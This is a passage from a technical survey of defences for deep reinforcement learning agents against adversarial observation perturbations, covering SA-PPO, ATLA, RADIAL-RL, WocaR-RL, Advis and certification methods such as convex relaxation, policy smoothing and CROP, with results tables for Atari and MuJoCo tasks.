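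A DQN agent needs a different penalty because its behaviour changes only when another action overtakes the best one. If $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value on the true observation, SA-DQN adds

$$\mathcal{R}_{DQN} = \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \left[\max_{a \neq a^*} Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\right],\, -c\right\}$$

The term in square brackets measures how far the value of the best other action exceeds that of $a^*$ on a perturbed observation. For example, if "up" is best on the true screen but some permitted perturbation gives "stay" a value of 2.0 and "up" only 1.7, the penalty is 0.3. The small constant $c$ sets a safety margin. With $c = 0.1$, the penalty stops falling once the value of "up" is at least 0.1 higher than that of any other action under every permitted perturbation, and further training can then focus on improving the agent's play.

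Both formulas contain a maximum over all permitted observations, which a computer can't find exactly for a large network. Zhang and colleagues used two approximations for PPO. Convex relaxation replaces the network's non-linear parts with simple bounds and calculates a range that must contain every possible output. The penalty computed from this range can be too large but never too small. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) searches for the worst observation by taking gradient steps with random nudges, as the MAD attack does. It can miss the worst observation and make the penalty too small. For DQN, ordinary PGD can replace SGLD.

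Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found an error in the released SGLD code. The trainer usually raises the budget gradually from zero, and in the early stages the faulty code made the random nudges so small that the search hardly left its starting point. Most later defences built on this code and contain the same error. Even without the error, ten SGLD steps found far smaller changes than convex relaxation allowed for. Another method came closer in a single step, by computing the gradient a tiny random distance from the true observation and then moving by the full budget.

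If the 2020 experiments used the faulty code, the error did not ruin them. The table shows each agent's natural return, followed by its return under the strongest of five attacks. The SA-PPO agents in the table used SGLD.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Adversarial training, half the steps | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | -11 / -12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
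| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

In all three tasks, SA-PPO agents trained with convex relaxation did somewhat worse under attack than these, scoring 4,690 in Humanoid, for example. Convex relaxation guarantees an upper limit on the penalty, but this didn't make the agents more robust here, possibly because the limit was too loose and penalised changes that no real observation could cause.

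Convex relaxation did better in Atari games. The next table shows natural scores and scores under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN with PGD | SA-DQN with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / -21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Agents trained with convex relaxation scored no lower under a 50-step attack than under a 10-step attack. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' view that the network, not the policy, is the main weakness of Atari agents.

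In Hopper, SA-PPO still lost about 60% of its return under attack. A heavier penalty doesn't necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\kappa$ to 1.0 there in 2021, the natural return dropped to 1,436. No value of $\kappa$ they tried made the agent as robust as those trained by their next method. The penalty trains an agent to ignore small differences between observations, but the agent doesn't learn what to do when a misleading observation does change its action.

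### An opponent that learns alongside the agent

The next method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), returns to adversarial training with a much better attacker. Zhang and colleagues start with untrained networks for the agent and the adversary. They hold the adversary fixed, let the agent play a batch of steps on perturbed observations, and update the agent with PPO. Then they hold the agent fixed, collect another batch, and update the adversary to lower the agent's reward. They repeat these two phases until training ends.

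The adversary starts out as unskilled as the agent, so the agent doesn't face an expert attacker early in training. The agent must learn only from the perturbed observations. When Zhang and colleagues let it learn from the true states instead, it did worse, presumably because it can't observe those states during an attack.

Because memory can help against a fixed adversary, Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with an LSTM, and in a further version added the SA-PPO penalty. For each method, the table shows the natural return of the agent with median robustness out of 21, followed by that agent's return under the strongest of six attacks.

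| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / -872 | 7,117 / -660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

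Without memory or the penalty, ATLA was less robust than SA-PPO in every task. (Zhang and colleagues write that it outperformed SA-PPO in Hopper and Walker2d, but their own figures show the opposite.) It did particularly badly in Ant, where the agent earned a reward of only 33 under attack. The adversary in Ant has to falsify 111 measurements at once, and an adversary that has trouble learning to do this doesn't train the agent well.

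Memory helped in all four tasks once the agent had trained against an adversary. Under attack in Ant, an LSTM agent earned a reward of -513 without such training and 716 after ATLA. Adding the penalty raised its reward to 3,765. In Walker2d, the penalty made almost no difference.

The full combination was the most robust in every task, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to it addressing the weaknesses of both the network and the policy. The experiment only partly supports this explanation, because it did not include an LSTM agent trained with the penalty but without the adversary. In Ant, where the penalty accounts for most of the improvement, such an agent might have done nearly as well with less computation.

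The six attacks also did not include PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues published later. Agents can also be trained against PA-AD, a method called PA-ATLA. This should help most in tasks with many measurements, such as Ant, where ATLA's own adversary is weak. But the attacker still needs its own practice runs, and Andam and colleagues found that PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long to train as ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah.

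### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Other methods avoid the extra work of training an attacker. They use convex relaxation to calculate the range of actions that a perturbation could provoke, then assess how much those actions would reduce the agent's reward.

RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this idea to one step at a time. PPO normally makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. As Andam and colleagues describe it, RADIAL-RL does the same but uses the lowest probability that any permitted observation could give a good action and the highest that one could give a bad action. If the agent takes a good action with probability 0.4, but a perturbation could lower this to 0.25, training tries to raise the 0.25. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the PPO loss under any permitted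 perturbation.

RADIAL-RL needs no extra play or network. But it estimates how good an action was from what followed in ordinary play, so it doesn't account for an attacker who is still active on the next step.

WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, does account for this. It trains an additional network $\underline{Q}$ to estimate the return from each action if the attack continues afterwards. The network learns to match the target

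$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',\hat{a})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, and $A_{adv}(s')$ the set of actions that a permitted perturbation could cause the agent to take in $s'$. This equation resembles the SA-MDP's equation for the worst-case return, except that the minimum is taken over actions instead of observations. A robot has far fewer motors than sensors, so the search is easier. The agent then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values.

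WocaR-RL also includes the SA-PPO penalty, but weights it more heavily in states where a wrong action could be disastrous. The weight is the difference between the state's ordinary value and the worst-case value of its worst action. A wrong step at the edge of a cliff would therefore incur a much larger penalty than the same step in a field. Andam and colleagues found that the released code omits these weights.

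The estimate tends to be too pessimistic because convex relaxation gives each motor a separate range. If one perturbation can weaken the left leg and another can weaken the right, the calculation may include an action that weakens both, even though no single observation would cause it.

Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, estimates an agent's return under attack from the episodes that PPO has already recorded, so it needs neither another network nor extra episodes. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that an attack would make more likely. Suppose an agent has recorded one good episode, with a return of 100, and one bad episode, with a return of 20. If an attack would make the good one half as likely and the bad one 1.5 times as likely, the estimated return under attack is $(0.5 \times 100 + 1.5 \times 20)/2 = 40$, compared with an ordinary average of 60.

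To find the weight of an episode, Advis multiplies a ratio for every step:

$$\rho = \prod_k \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{old}(a_k|s_k)}$$

Each ratio divides RADIAL-RL's pessimistic probability by the probability with which the agent took the action. Because the ratios multiply, the estimate reflects how small changes add up over an episode. The agent can then learn to raise the estimated return or to narrow the gap between the estimated and ordinary returns.

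Multiplying the ratios also makes the estimate unstable. Over a 100-step stretch, the weight is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and about 13,800 if every ratio is 1.1. Andam and colleagues therefore raise the budget gradually and use short stretches of each episode and versions of the estimator that vary less. In their tests, versions that divide by the sum of the weights generally produced more robust agents. None of the three training objectives they tried was best in every task, so a user has to tune this choice as well.

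The Advis paper describes the estimates as unbiased, or at least as approaching the correct value with enough data. This is true of importance sampling when the probabilities in the numerator come from a real policy, but the pessimistic probabilities may not come from one. Suppose that pushing hard left or hard right is good and doing nothing is bad. An attacker has to shift the agent's average force to the right to make a hard left push less likely, and to the left to make a hard right push less likely. No single observation does both, yet Advis assigns both actions their lowest probability. The estimates are better understood as a training signal that takes little compute than as a measurement of the agent's return under attack.

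### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

In HalfCheetah, SA-PPO reduced the natural return from 7,117 to 3,632 but raised the return under the strongest attack from -660 to 3,028. It therefore improves the average return only if the attack occurs in more than about 49% of episodes. For ATLA with memory and the penalty, which kept a natural return of 6,157, the threshold is about 15%.

The loss in natural return therefore depends heavily on the method, and the most robust HalfCheetah agent did not lose the most. Tuning probably matters too. Andam and colleagues retrained an agent with the SA-PPO penalty on a newer version of HalfCheetah and obtained a natural return of 4,903 and a worst return under attack of 3,796. These results can't be compared exactly with those of 2021 because the simulator changed, but both figures are well above the earlier ones.

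In Humanoid, by contrast, SA-PPO raised the natural return from 5,271 to 6,624. Humanoid has 376 measurements, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that the penalty helps in environments with many measurements, which are hard to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect in Ant, which has 111, differed between training algorithms. The same kind of penalty raised the natural return in Ant from 1,487 to 2,186 with DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions, but lowered it from 5,687 to 4,292 with PPO.

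The quality of the ordinary agent fits these results better. The DDPG agent in Ant was poor and had much to gain from smoother behaviour, whereas the PPO agent was already good. The ordinary Humanoid agent was unreliable. Its natural return had a standard deviation of 1,074 between episodes, compared with 26 for SA-PPO, and it scored slightly higher with random noise in its observations (5,648) than without. Some of SA-PPO's gain may therefore come from avoiding occasional falls.

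A loss of natural performance is more likely when an agent already performs well by reacting sharply to small differences, because a penalty on sharp reactions removes useful ones along with harmful ones. This may have happened in HalfCheetah, although no experiment has isolated the cause. Freeway shows the trade-off on a small scale. The agent trained with PGD kept its natural score of 34 but fell to 24 under attack, while the agent trained with convex relaxation scored 30 with and without the attack.

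### Matching the attack to the situation

All of these methods use the same budget in every state, apart from raising it gradually at the start of training. Schott and colleagues instead vary the attack's strength with the situation, so that a task which is possible without an attack remains possible under it. They call an attack reward-preserving if, for every state and action, an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve

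$$Q_{attacked} \geq Q_{worst} + \alpha\,(Q_{natural} - Q_{worst})$$

$Q_{natural}$ is the best possible return without an attack, and $Q_{worst}$ is the best possible return against the strongest attack. The parameter $\alpha$ is the fraction of the difference that the agent must still be able to obtain under attack. If these returns are 100 and 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must remain possible. A strong perturbation may satisfy this condition in the field, but only a weak one will on the bridge.

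$\alpha$ also determines how much natural return the agent should give up for safety. Ignoring a correction term, an agent trained this way should switch to a safer route only if the gain in worst-case return exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in natural return. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a safer route that lowers natural return by 10 is worthwhile only if it raises worst-case return by more than 15.

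Nobody knows the best possible returns in a complex environment, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with a network that predicts the return of a slightly older copy of the agent at each attack strength. At every step, they find the largest of 40 strengths that meets the condition. They then draw the actual strength at random, mostly below that limit, because the network also has to be trained on some stronger attacks.

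They tested the method on a HalfCheetah agent that could already run, and trained it for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed perturbation strength withstood perturbations of about that size but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. This contradicts what Kos and Song saw in Pong, where resistance carried over to other strengths. Choosing the training strength at random worked better, and the reward-preserving method with $\alpha = 0.6$ was better still, both with and without an attack.

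These results come from one task, with three training runs per setting. The main test used the same one-step gradient attack as training, and the comparison included neither SA-PPO nor ATLA. The results therefore support adapting attack strength during training, but they do not show that the resulting agent would withstand a learned adversary.

### Which defence leads in 2026?

Published scores for different defences are hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks. Andam and colleagues rewrote six defences in a common code library and tested all six against the same attacks. They trained every agent for 2 million steps with PPO, using the same small network without memory. For each agent, they then trained 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 of the earlier learned adversary and 432 of Robust Sarsa, an attack that uses its own critic. Previous studies used 30 to 216 attackers.

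The table shows training time on HalfCheetah relative to ordinary PPO, then natural return and return under the strongest attack. "Penalty" refers to the method behind SA-PPO.

| Method | Training time | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.9 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL-RL | 2.0 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 2.1 | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
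| PA-ATLA | 3.9 | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.1 | 5,666 / -89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 1.4 | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest return under the strongest attack in all three tasks and trained faster than the other defences. In HalfCheetah, it beat RADIAL-RL by only 83 points, while returns varied by several hundred between episodes. Its lead was clear in Hopper and Walker2d, but its return without an attack in those tasks was about a quarter lower than that of the agent trained with the penalty.

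The ranking also depends on how much weight the worst attacker gets. In Walker2d, Advis beat the penalty when Andam and colleagues averaged over the strongest 1% or 2% of attackers, but the penalty did better when they included more, up to 10%. Averages over all attackers can be more misleading. In another comparison, of five agents against 432 attackers, both the mean and the median favoured an agent that failed almost completely against some attackers.

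The attackers' settings mattered a great deal. Andam and colleagues attacked six defences with 432 versions of PA-AD, which differed in settings such as the learning rate, and found that the strongest 5% against each defence overlapped very little. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses its settings on another may therefore conclude that the second agent is robust when the attack is just badly tuned. For Robust Sarsa, random searches over as many as 56 settings never beat the full search of 432, although the larger ones came close. The full evaluation of the six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per task.

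Andam and colleagues got poor results for ATLA and WocaR-RL, but they tested each idea on its own. They therefore left the SA-PPO penalty out of every other method, although WocaR-RL as published includes a version of it. They also tested ATLA without the memory that had improved it in every task in 2021. Their comparison shows that neither an adversary nor a worst-case value network protects an agent well by itself in these tasks, but not how the complete methods would rank.

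The comparison did not include the strongest combination of 2021, ATLA with an LSTM and the penalty. Its reported returns under attack were 4,806 in HalfCheetah, 1,772 in Hopper and 3,239 in Walker2d, all higher than those of Advis. But these returns were measured in an older simulator and against fewer attackers, which did not include PA-AD. Advis is the best supported choice for a small network without memory. It is not known whether Advis would beat the older combination under the same attacks, or whether adding memory would improve Advis.

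## Can an agent's robustness be proved?

An agent that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within a stated budget, including those nobody has tried.

Certificates differ in what they guarantee. An action certificate guarantees that no permitted perturbation can change the agent's action in a given state. A return certificate guarantees that no permitted attack can push the return below a stated value. A safety certificate guarantees that the agent can't reach a dangerous state, such as a collision.

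A return certificate usually concerns the average over many episodes, so it can hold even if an attack causes occasional disasters. If an attack causes a collision in 1% of episodes, and each collision subtracts 100 points, the expected return falls by only 1 point.

A safety certificate requires bounds on the environment's behaviour as well as the network's. Suppose a cart is 1 metre from a wall, and perturbed observations can make it move up to 0.3 metres towards the wall per step. After three steps it has moved at most 0.9 metres, so it can't have hit the wall. After four steps it may have moved 1.2 metres, so the proof fails. The methods below certify actions or returns, and none of them proves that a dangerous state is out of reach.

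### When one action escapes

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacker can't change what happens, so the return is also certain. This no longer holds if even one action lacks a certificate, because the agent may then act differently and reach states outside the original episode, where that episode's certificates don't apply.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how many versions of an episode must be played out to recover a guarantee on the return. If $n$ decisions lack a certificate and each has $m$ possible actions, finding the worst version means playing out $m^n$ of them. (Their appendix prints this as $n^m$.) With 16 such decisions and two possible actions at each, that is 65,536 versions. More are needed if the new versions contain further uncertified decisions.

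Even when every action in an episode has a certificate, the guarantee holds only for the starting conditions tested, and an Atari game can start in too many ways to check them all.

### Pushing bounds through a network

Certifying an action requires knowing how far a perturbation can move the network's outputs. The method that requires the least computation, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero.

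Suppose a network receives a single number $x$. Its true value is 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so the attacker can show anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Two neurons and two Q-values follow:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$$

$$Q(\text{up}) = h_1, \qquad Q(\text{stay}) = h_2 + 0.6$$

On the true observation, "up" is worth 1.0 and "stay" 0.6, so the agent moves up. With interval bounds, $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The sum $4x-2$ lies between -0.4 and 0.4, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4, and "stay" is worth between 0.6 and 1.0. The lowest value for "up" (0.8) is below the highest value for "stay" (1.0), so interval bounds can't certify the action.

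Yet no attacker can change the agent's choice. "Up" is worth 0.8 only if $x$ is 0.4, and "stay" is worth 1.0 only if $x$ is 0.6, so the two values can't occur together. Interval bounds don't account for both values depending on the same $x$.

Convex relaxation keeps track of it. It encloses the bent ReLU function between straight lines, which are easy to carry through later layers. For a sum $z$ between -0.4 and 0.4, the neuron's output never exceeds $0.5z + 0.2$. Inserting $z = 4x-2$ gives $h_2 \le 2x - 0.8$, and therefore

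$$Q(\text{up}) - Q(\text{stay}) \ge 2x - (2x - 0.8) - 0.6 = 0.2$$

"Up" stays ahead by at least 0.2 for every permitted observation, which certifies the action. The bound happens to be exact here, but in a deep network each relaxed neuron can add slack, so the final bound may be far from the true value.

Zhang and colleagues combined interval bounds with a relaxation that works backwards from the output, which takes a few times as long as running the network normally. They avoided pure interval bounds because earlier studies had found that training with them was unstable. The same calculation supplies the penalty used to train some SA-DQN and SA-PPO agents to be robust.

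An agent can also use such bounds to choose its actions. CARRL, a 2019 method by Lütjens, Everett and How, computes the lowest Q-value each action could have, given the possible error in the observation, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. In the example, it would choose "up" because 0.8 is more than 0.6. But these are bounds on the network's estimates. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that they don't guarantee the reward the agent receives.

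### How many actions can be certified?

Zhang and colleagues measured the action certification rate, the share of an agent's actions that provably stay the same under any perturbation within the budget. They set the budget at 1/255 and averaged the rate over 50 episodes.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
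| SA-DQN with PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SA-DQN with convex relaxation | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

The Pong agent trained with PGD had a rate of zero, although it kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack, the only attack that Zhang and colleagues report for it. The rate of zero means that the calculated bounds were too wide to rule out an attacker changing the agent's actions, not that an attacker can change them. Unlike training with PGD, training with convex relaxation pushes the network towards weights that give narrow bounds. The PGD-trained agent might be robust, or a better attack might defeat it.

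The same gap appears in RoadRunner, but it is smaller. The agent trained with convex relaxation scored about 44,700 under a 50-step attack, as much as it did without an attack, but more than half of its actions had no certificate. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, about 525 would have no certificate. Even if the agent had only two possible actions at each of those, checking every version of the episode would mean playing more than $10^{158}$ games.

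For agents that output continuous forces, almost any perturbation changes the action slightly, so it is impossible to guarantee that the action stays the same. Zhang and colleagues instead bounded how much the action could change. In five simulated tasks, the bounds for robustly trained DDPG agents were several times smaller than those for the comparison agents. Turning such a bound into a guaranteed return requires knowing how the environment responds to each small change in force, which they considered too hard for all but the simplest tasks.

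### Hiding the attack in noise

Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem of uncertified actions by certifying the return directly. They adapted randomised smoothing, a method for certifying image classifiers that adds random noise to the input. Their version, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the agent sees it.

If the attacker shifts an observation by much less than $\sigma$, most of the resulting noisy observations could just as well have come from the original. The two sets of noisy observations are nearly the same, so the agent can't react very differently to them.

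Suppose that without an attacker, the smoothed agent achieves some result, such as winning a point in Pong, with probability at least $p$. Kumar and colleagues proved that under any attack with total budget $B$, it still achieves this result with probability at least

$$\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. An agent that wins 90% of the time without an attack is guaranteed to win at least 78% of the time if $B$ is half of $\sigma$. The guarantee drops to 61% if $B$ equals $\sigma$ and to 24% if $B$ is twice $\sigma$. More noise makes $B/\sigma$ smaller but also makes the agent play worse, which lowers $p$.

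For games with many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues applied the bound to the chance of reaching each score and combined the results into a bound on the average score.

### An attacker who watches and adapts

The formula is the same as for image classifiers, but the proof for classifiers doesn't apply to agents. That proof requires the attacker to choose the perturbation before the noise is drawn. The noisy inputs with and without the attack then have identical, spherically symmetric distributions, except that one is shifted from the other, and the proof depends on how much they overlap.

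During an episode, the attacker can watch the agent's actions, and the first action may reveal whether the first noise sample was positive or negative. The attacker might then shift the second observation only if the first noise was positive. If we plot each episode's two noisy observations as a point, this shifts half of the cloud of points and leaves the rest in place. The cloud is no longer round, so the proof for classifiers doesn't apply.

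Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof by giving the attacker one budget for the whole episode. The square root of the sum of squared changes to every value at every step may not exceed $B$. The attacker may spread the changes evenly over the episode or save them for the moment when the ball reaches the paddle.

The proof begins by showing that random choices don't help the attacker, because some fixed set of choices always does at least as much damage. It then works backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything up to a certain step is known, the remaining noise is again spread equally in every direction, and a shift of a given length is equally harmful in the worst case whatever its direction. The attacker's budget for the last step can therefore be moved to the step before without changing the worst-case bound. Repeating this moves the entire budget to the first observation, where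 the attacker has not yet seen anything to adapt to.

Attacking the first observation isn't necessarily the best strategy against a real agent. The bound comes from the worst combination of agent and environment among all those that achieve the result with probability $p$. That combination is a one-step game in which the agent's action depends on whether a single number is above a threshold. Kumar and colleagues call their bound tight because this game reaches it exactly. The bound for a Pong agent may still be far below the worst return that an attacker could cause.

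### Certified and observed returns

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing in Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill) and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. Pong episodes ended after one point, usually within about 100 steps, and Freeway episodes were limited to 250 steps. The attacker could alter each frame only once, when it first appeared, so the tests avoided the objection Hussenot and colleagues had raised against attacks on stored frames. Each certificate used 10,000 episodes without an attacker and held with 95% confidence.

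In Pong and Cartpole, smoothed agents had a higher guaranteed average than undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. The attacker used its perturbation budget only when the Q-values indicated that a wrong action would substantially lower the expected return. Smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were too conservative or their attack on the smoothed agents was too weak, since the added noise makes such agents hard to attack.

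The certificates did not extend well to a full game of Pong. Long episodes are difficult to certify because the attacker's changes accumulate. If an attacker can change every observation by a tenth of $\sigma$, the total comes to $\sigma$ after 100 steps and about $3.2\sigma$ after 1,000. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time without an attack, the guaranteed success rate drops from 61% at 100 steps to 3% at 1,000.

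Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used a separate budget for each step and certified both actions and returns. For actions, they averaged each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and let the agent choose the action with the highest average. This action provably stays the same if the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

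Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, the radius is 0.042. More noise increases the first factor but tends to bring the two averages closer. A network's possible Q-values have no known limits, so Wu and colleagues estimated the range from a sample of states and clipped values outside it.

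A radius of 0.042 would cover a change to one pixel of almost 11 steps of 8-bit brightness. But changing all 28,224 values in an Atari observation by one step has a Euclidean length of 0.66. With the same Q-values, covering that attack would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image. The certificates in *CROP* and those for SA-DQN therefore cover quite different attacks.

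Wu and colleagues offered several bounds on the return. One treats the noise in a whole episode as a single long input and limits how fast the average return can change with it. This bound tends to be loose, so they added a tighter one on percentiles of the return, such as the median. The argument by itself covers only perturbations fixed in advance. Covering an attacker who adapts to the noise requires a proof like that of Kumar and colleagues.

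Their other approach addresses the branching problem directly by determining which actions a perturbation could cause at each step and searching the resulting episodes for the lowest return. This gives an absolute lower bound, but the search can still grow quickly if many actions are uncertain.

Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods in Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving task. RADIAL-RL had the strongest certificates in Freeway. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically, which fits the earlier finding that an attacker gains most by choosing the right moment. The agents' returns under attack were often close to the certified bounds. In those cases, there is little room for a stronger attack to lower the return or for a better proof to raise the bound.

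### Certifying more than the average

An average return can hide a large risk. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certified a measure that penalises variable returns:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}], \qquad \beta < 0$$

$R$ is the return of an episode, and a more negative $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Suppose one agent always earns 10, while another earns 0 or 22 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 11, but with $\beta = -0.1$ the measure gives it only 5.9, compared with 10 for the first.

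Li and colleagues' certificate applies to agents with Gaussian noise in their observations and, like that of Kumar and colleagues, assumes a limit on the attacker's total perturbation over the whole episode. They consider every distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one, instead of searching through perturbations. This larger set is easier to search, and it reduces the problem to choosing two numbers. They estimate the result from sampled episodes and lower it enough to hold with 99% confidence.

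They work out how large the set must be by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. They justify this by noting that an early perturbation affects everything that follows, but that doesn't rule out more damage from later perturbations. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues appears to supply the missing proof for the two kinds of budget tested here. It limits how much even an adaptive attacker can change the probability of any result, and the limit is the same as for a single shift of the first observation.

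Li and colleagues tested agents on Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft), CartPole and a problem about when to repair a machine. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for average return, especially with large budgets. This held even when the certificate covered only average return. Too much caution lowered the bounds again. In Lunar Lander, they rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from -0.3 to -0.7, then fell at -0.8.

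The repair problem suggests a reason. Repairing a worn machine early costs 2, and repairing it after it breaks down costs 5. A cautious agent repairs sooner, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes its decision less likely to change when the observation is slightly wrong. But a misleading observation can still delay the repair, so the benefit may come mostly from the safety margin, since a machine repaired a little later than planned probably won't have broken down yet.

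It is hard to tell how tight these bounds are, because Li and colleagues did not attack the agents. For much of the range they studied, the bounds can't be very informative. In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budget went up to 1. With a budget of only 0.2, the policy-smoothing formula lowers the guaranteed chance of success from 99% to less than 5%, and no certificate that relies on the noise alone can guarantee more.

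### What the proofs take for granted

All these certificates require someone to specify in advance what the attacker can change and by how much.

| Certificate | What it guarantees | Attacker's budget | What it is computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | The action in each state visited | Maximum change per value, at every step | The network's weights and the episodes played |
| Policy smoothing | The chance of a result, or the average return | Euclidean length over the whole episode | Sampled episodes |
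| *CROP*, actions | The action in one state | Euclidean length at each step | Noisy copies of the observation |
| *CROP*, return | Average, percentile or lowest return | Euclidean length at each step | Sampled episodes or a search through possible ones |
| Li and colleagues | A measure of return that penalises risk | Length over the whole episode, in several norms | Sampled episodes |

The false ball in Pong shows how much the choice of budget matters. Drawing it turns 28 values from black to white, which changes each of them by 255 times the budget in the SA-DQN tests. The perfect certification rate in Pong therefore doesn't cover this attack, which one of the first experiments used. Whether a defence also helps against such perturbations has to be tested experimentally.

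Sampling also assumes that the agent will be used under the conditions simulated in the test. A confidence level of 95% or 99% allows for bad luck in the episodes drawn, but the episodes all come from the same simulator and the same range of starting states. If a real robot has more friction than its simulated version, or starts in a position the simulator never produced, the certified return may not hold even without an attacker.

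## Do the defences hold against perturbations they were not trained on?

Researchers designed most of the defences described so far for an attacker who may change each number in an observation by at most $\epsilon$. This limit rules out some changes that hardly alter a picture. For example, moving a Pong screen one pixel to the left switches pixels at the edge of the ball between light and dark, which far exceeds the usual limit of 1/255.

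The limit also allows changes that don't alter what the picture shows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Xiaolin Sun's group at Tulane University, gives an example from a driving simulator in which a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 covers the street in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they were.

### Blur, rotation and brightness

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the frames that agents received in five Atari games, using changes an attacker can make without gradients. She tilted the frames by 1.4 to 5 degrees, moved them by one or two pixels, blurred them, warped their perspective, added compression artefacts, or changed their brightness and contrast. In Pong, each of these changes reduced an ordinary agent's score to between -19.4 and -21, compared with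 -20.8 under a gradient attack.

She then tried the same changes on agents trained with the SA-DQN penalty or with RADIAL-RL. The table shows the damage on a scale where 0 is the usual score and 1 is the game's minimum score.

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL-RL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
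| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Robust training helped against blur, especially for SA-DQN in BankHeist, but against few other perturbations. The table can't show whether it also did harm, because the ordinary agents had already lost nearly all their reward.

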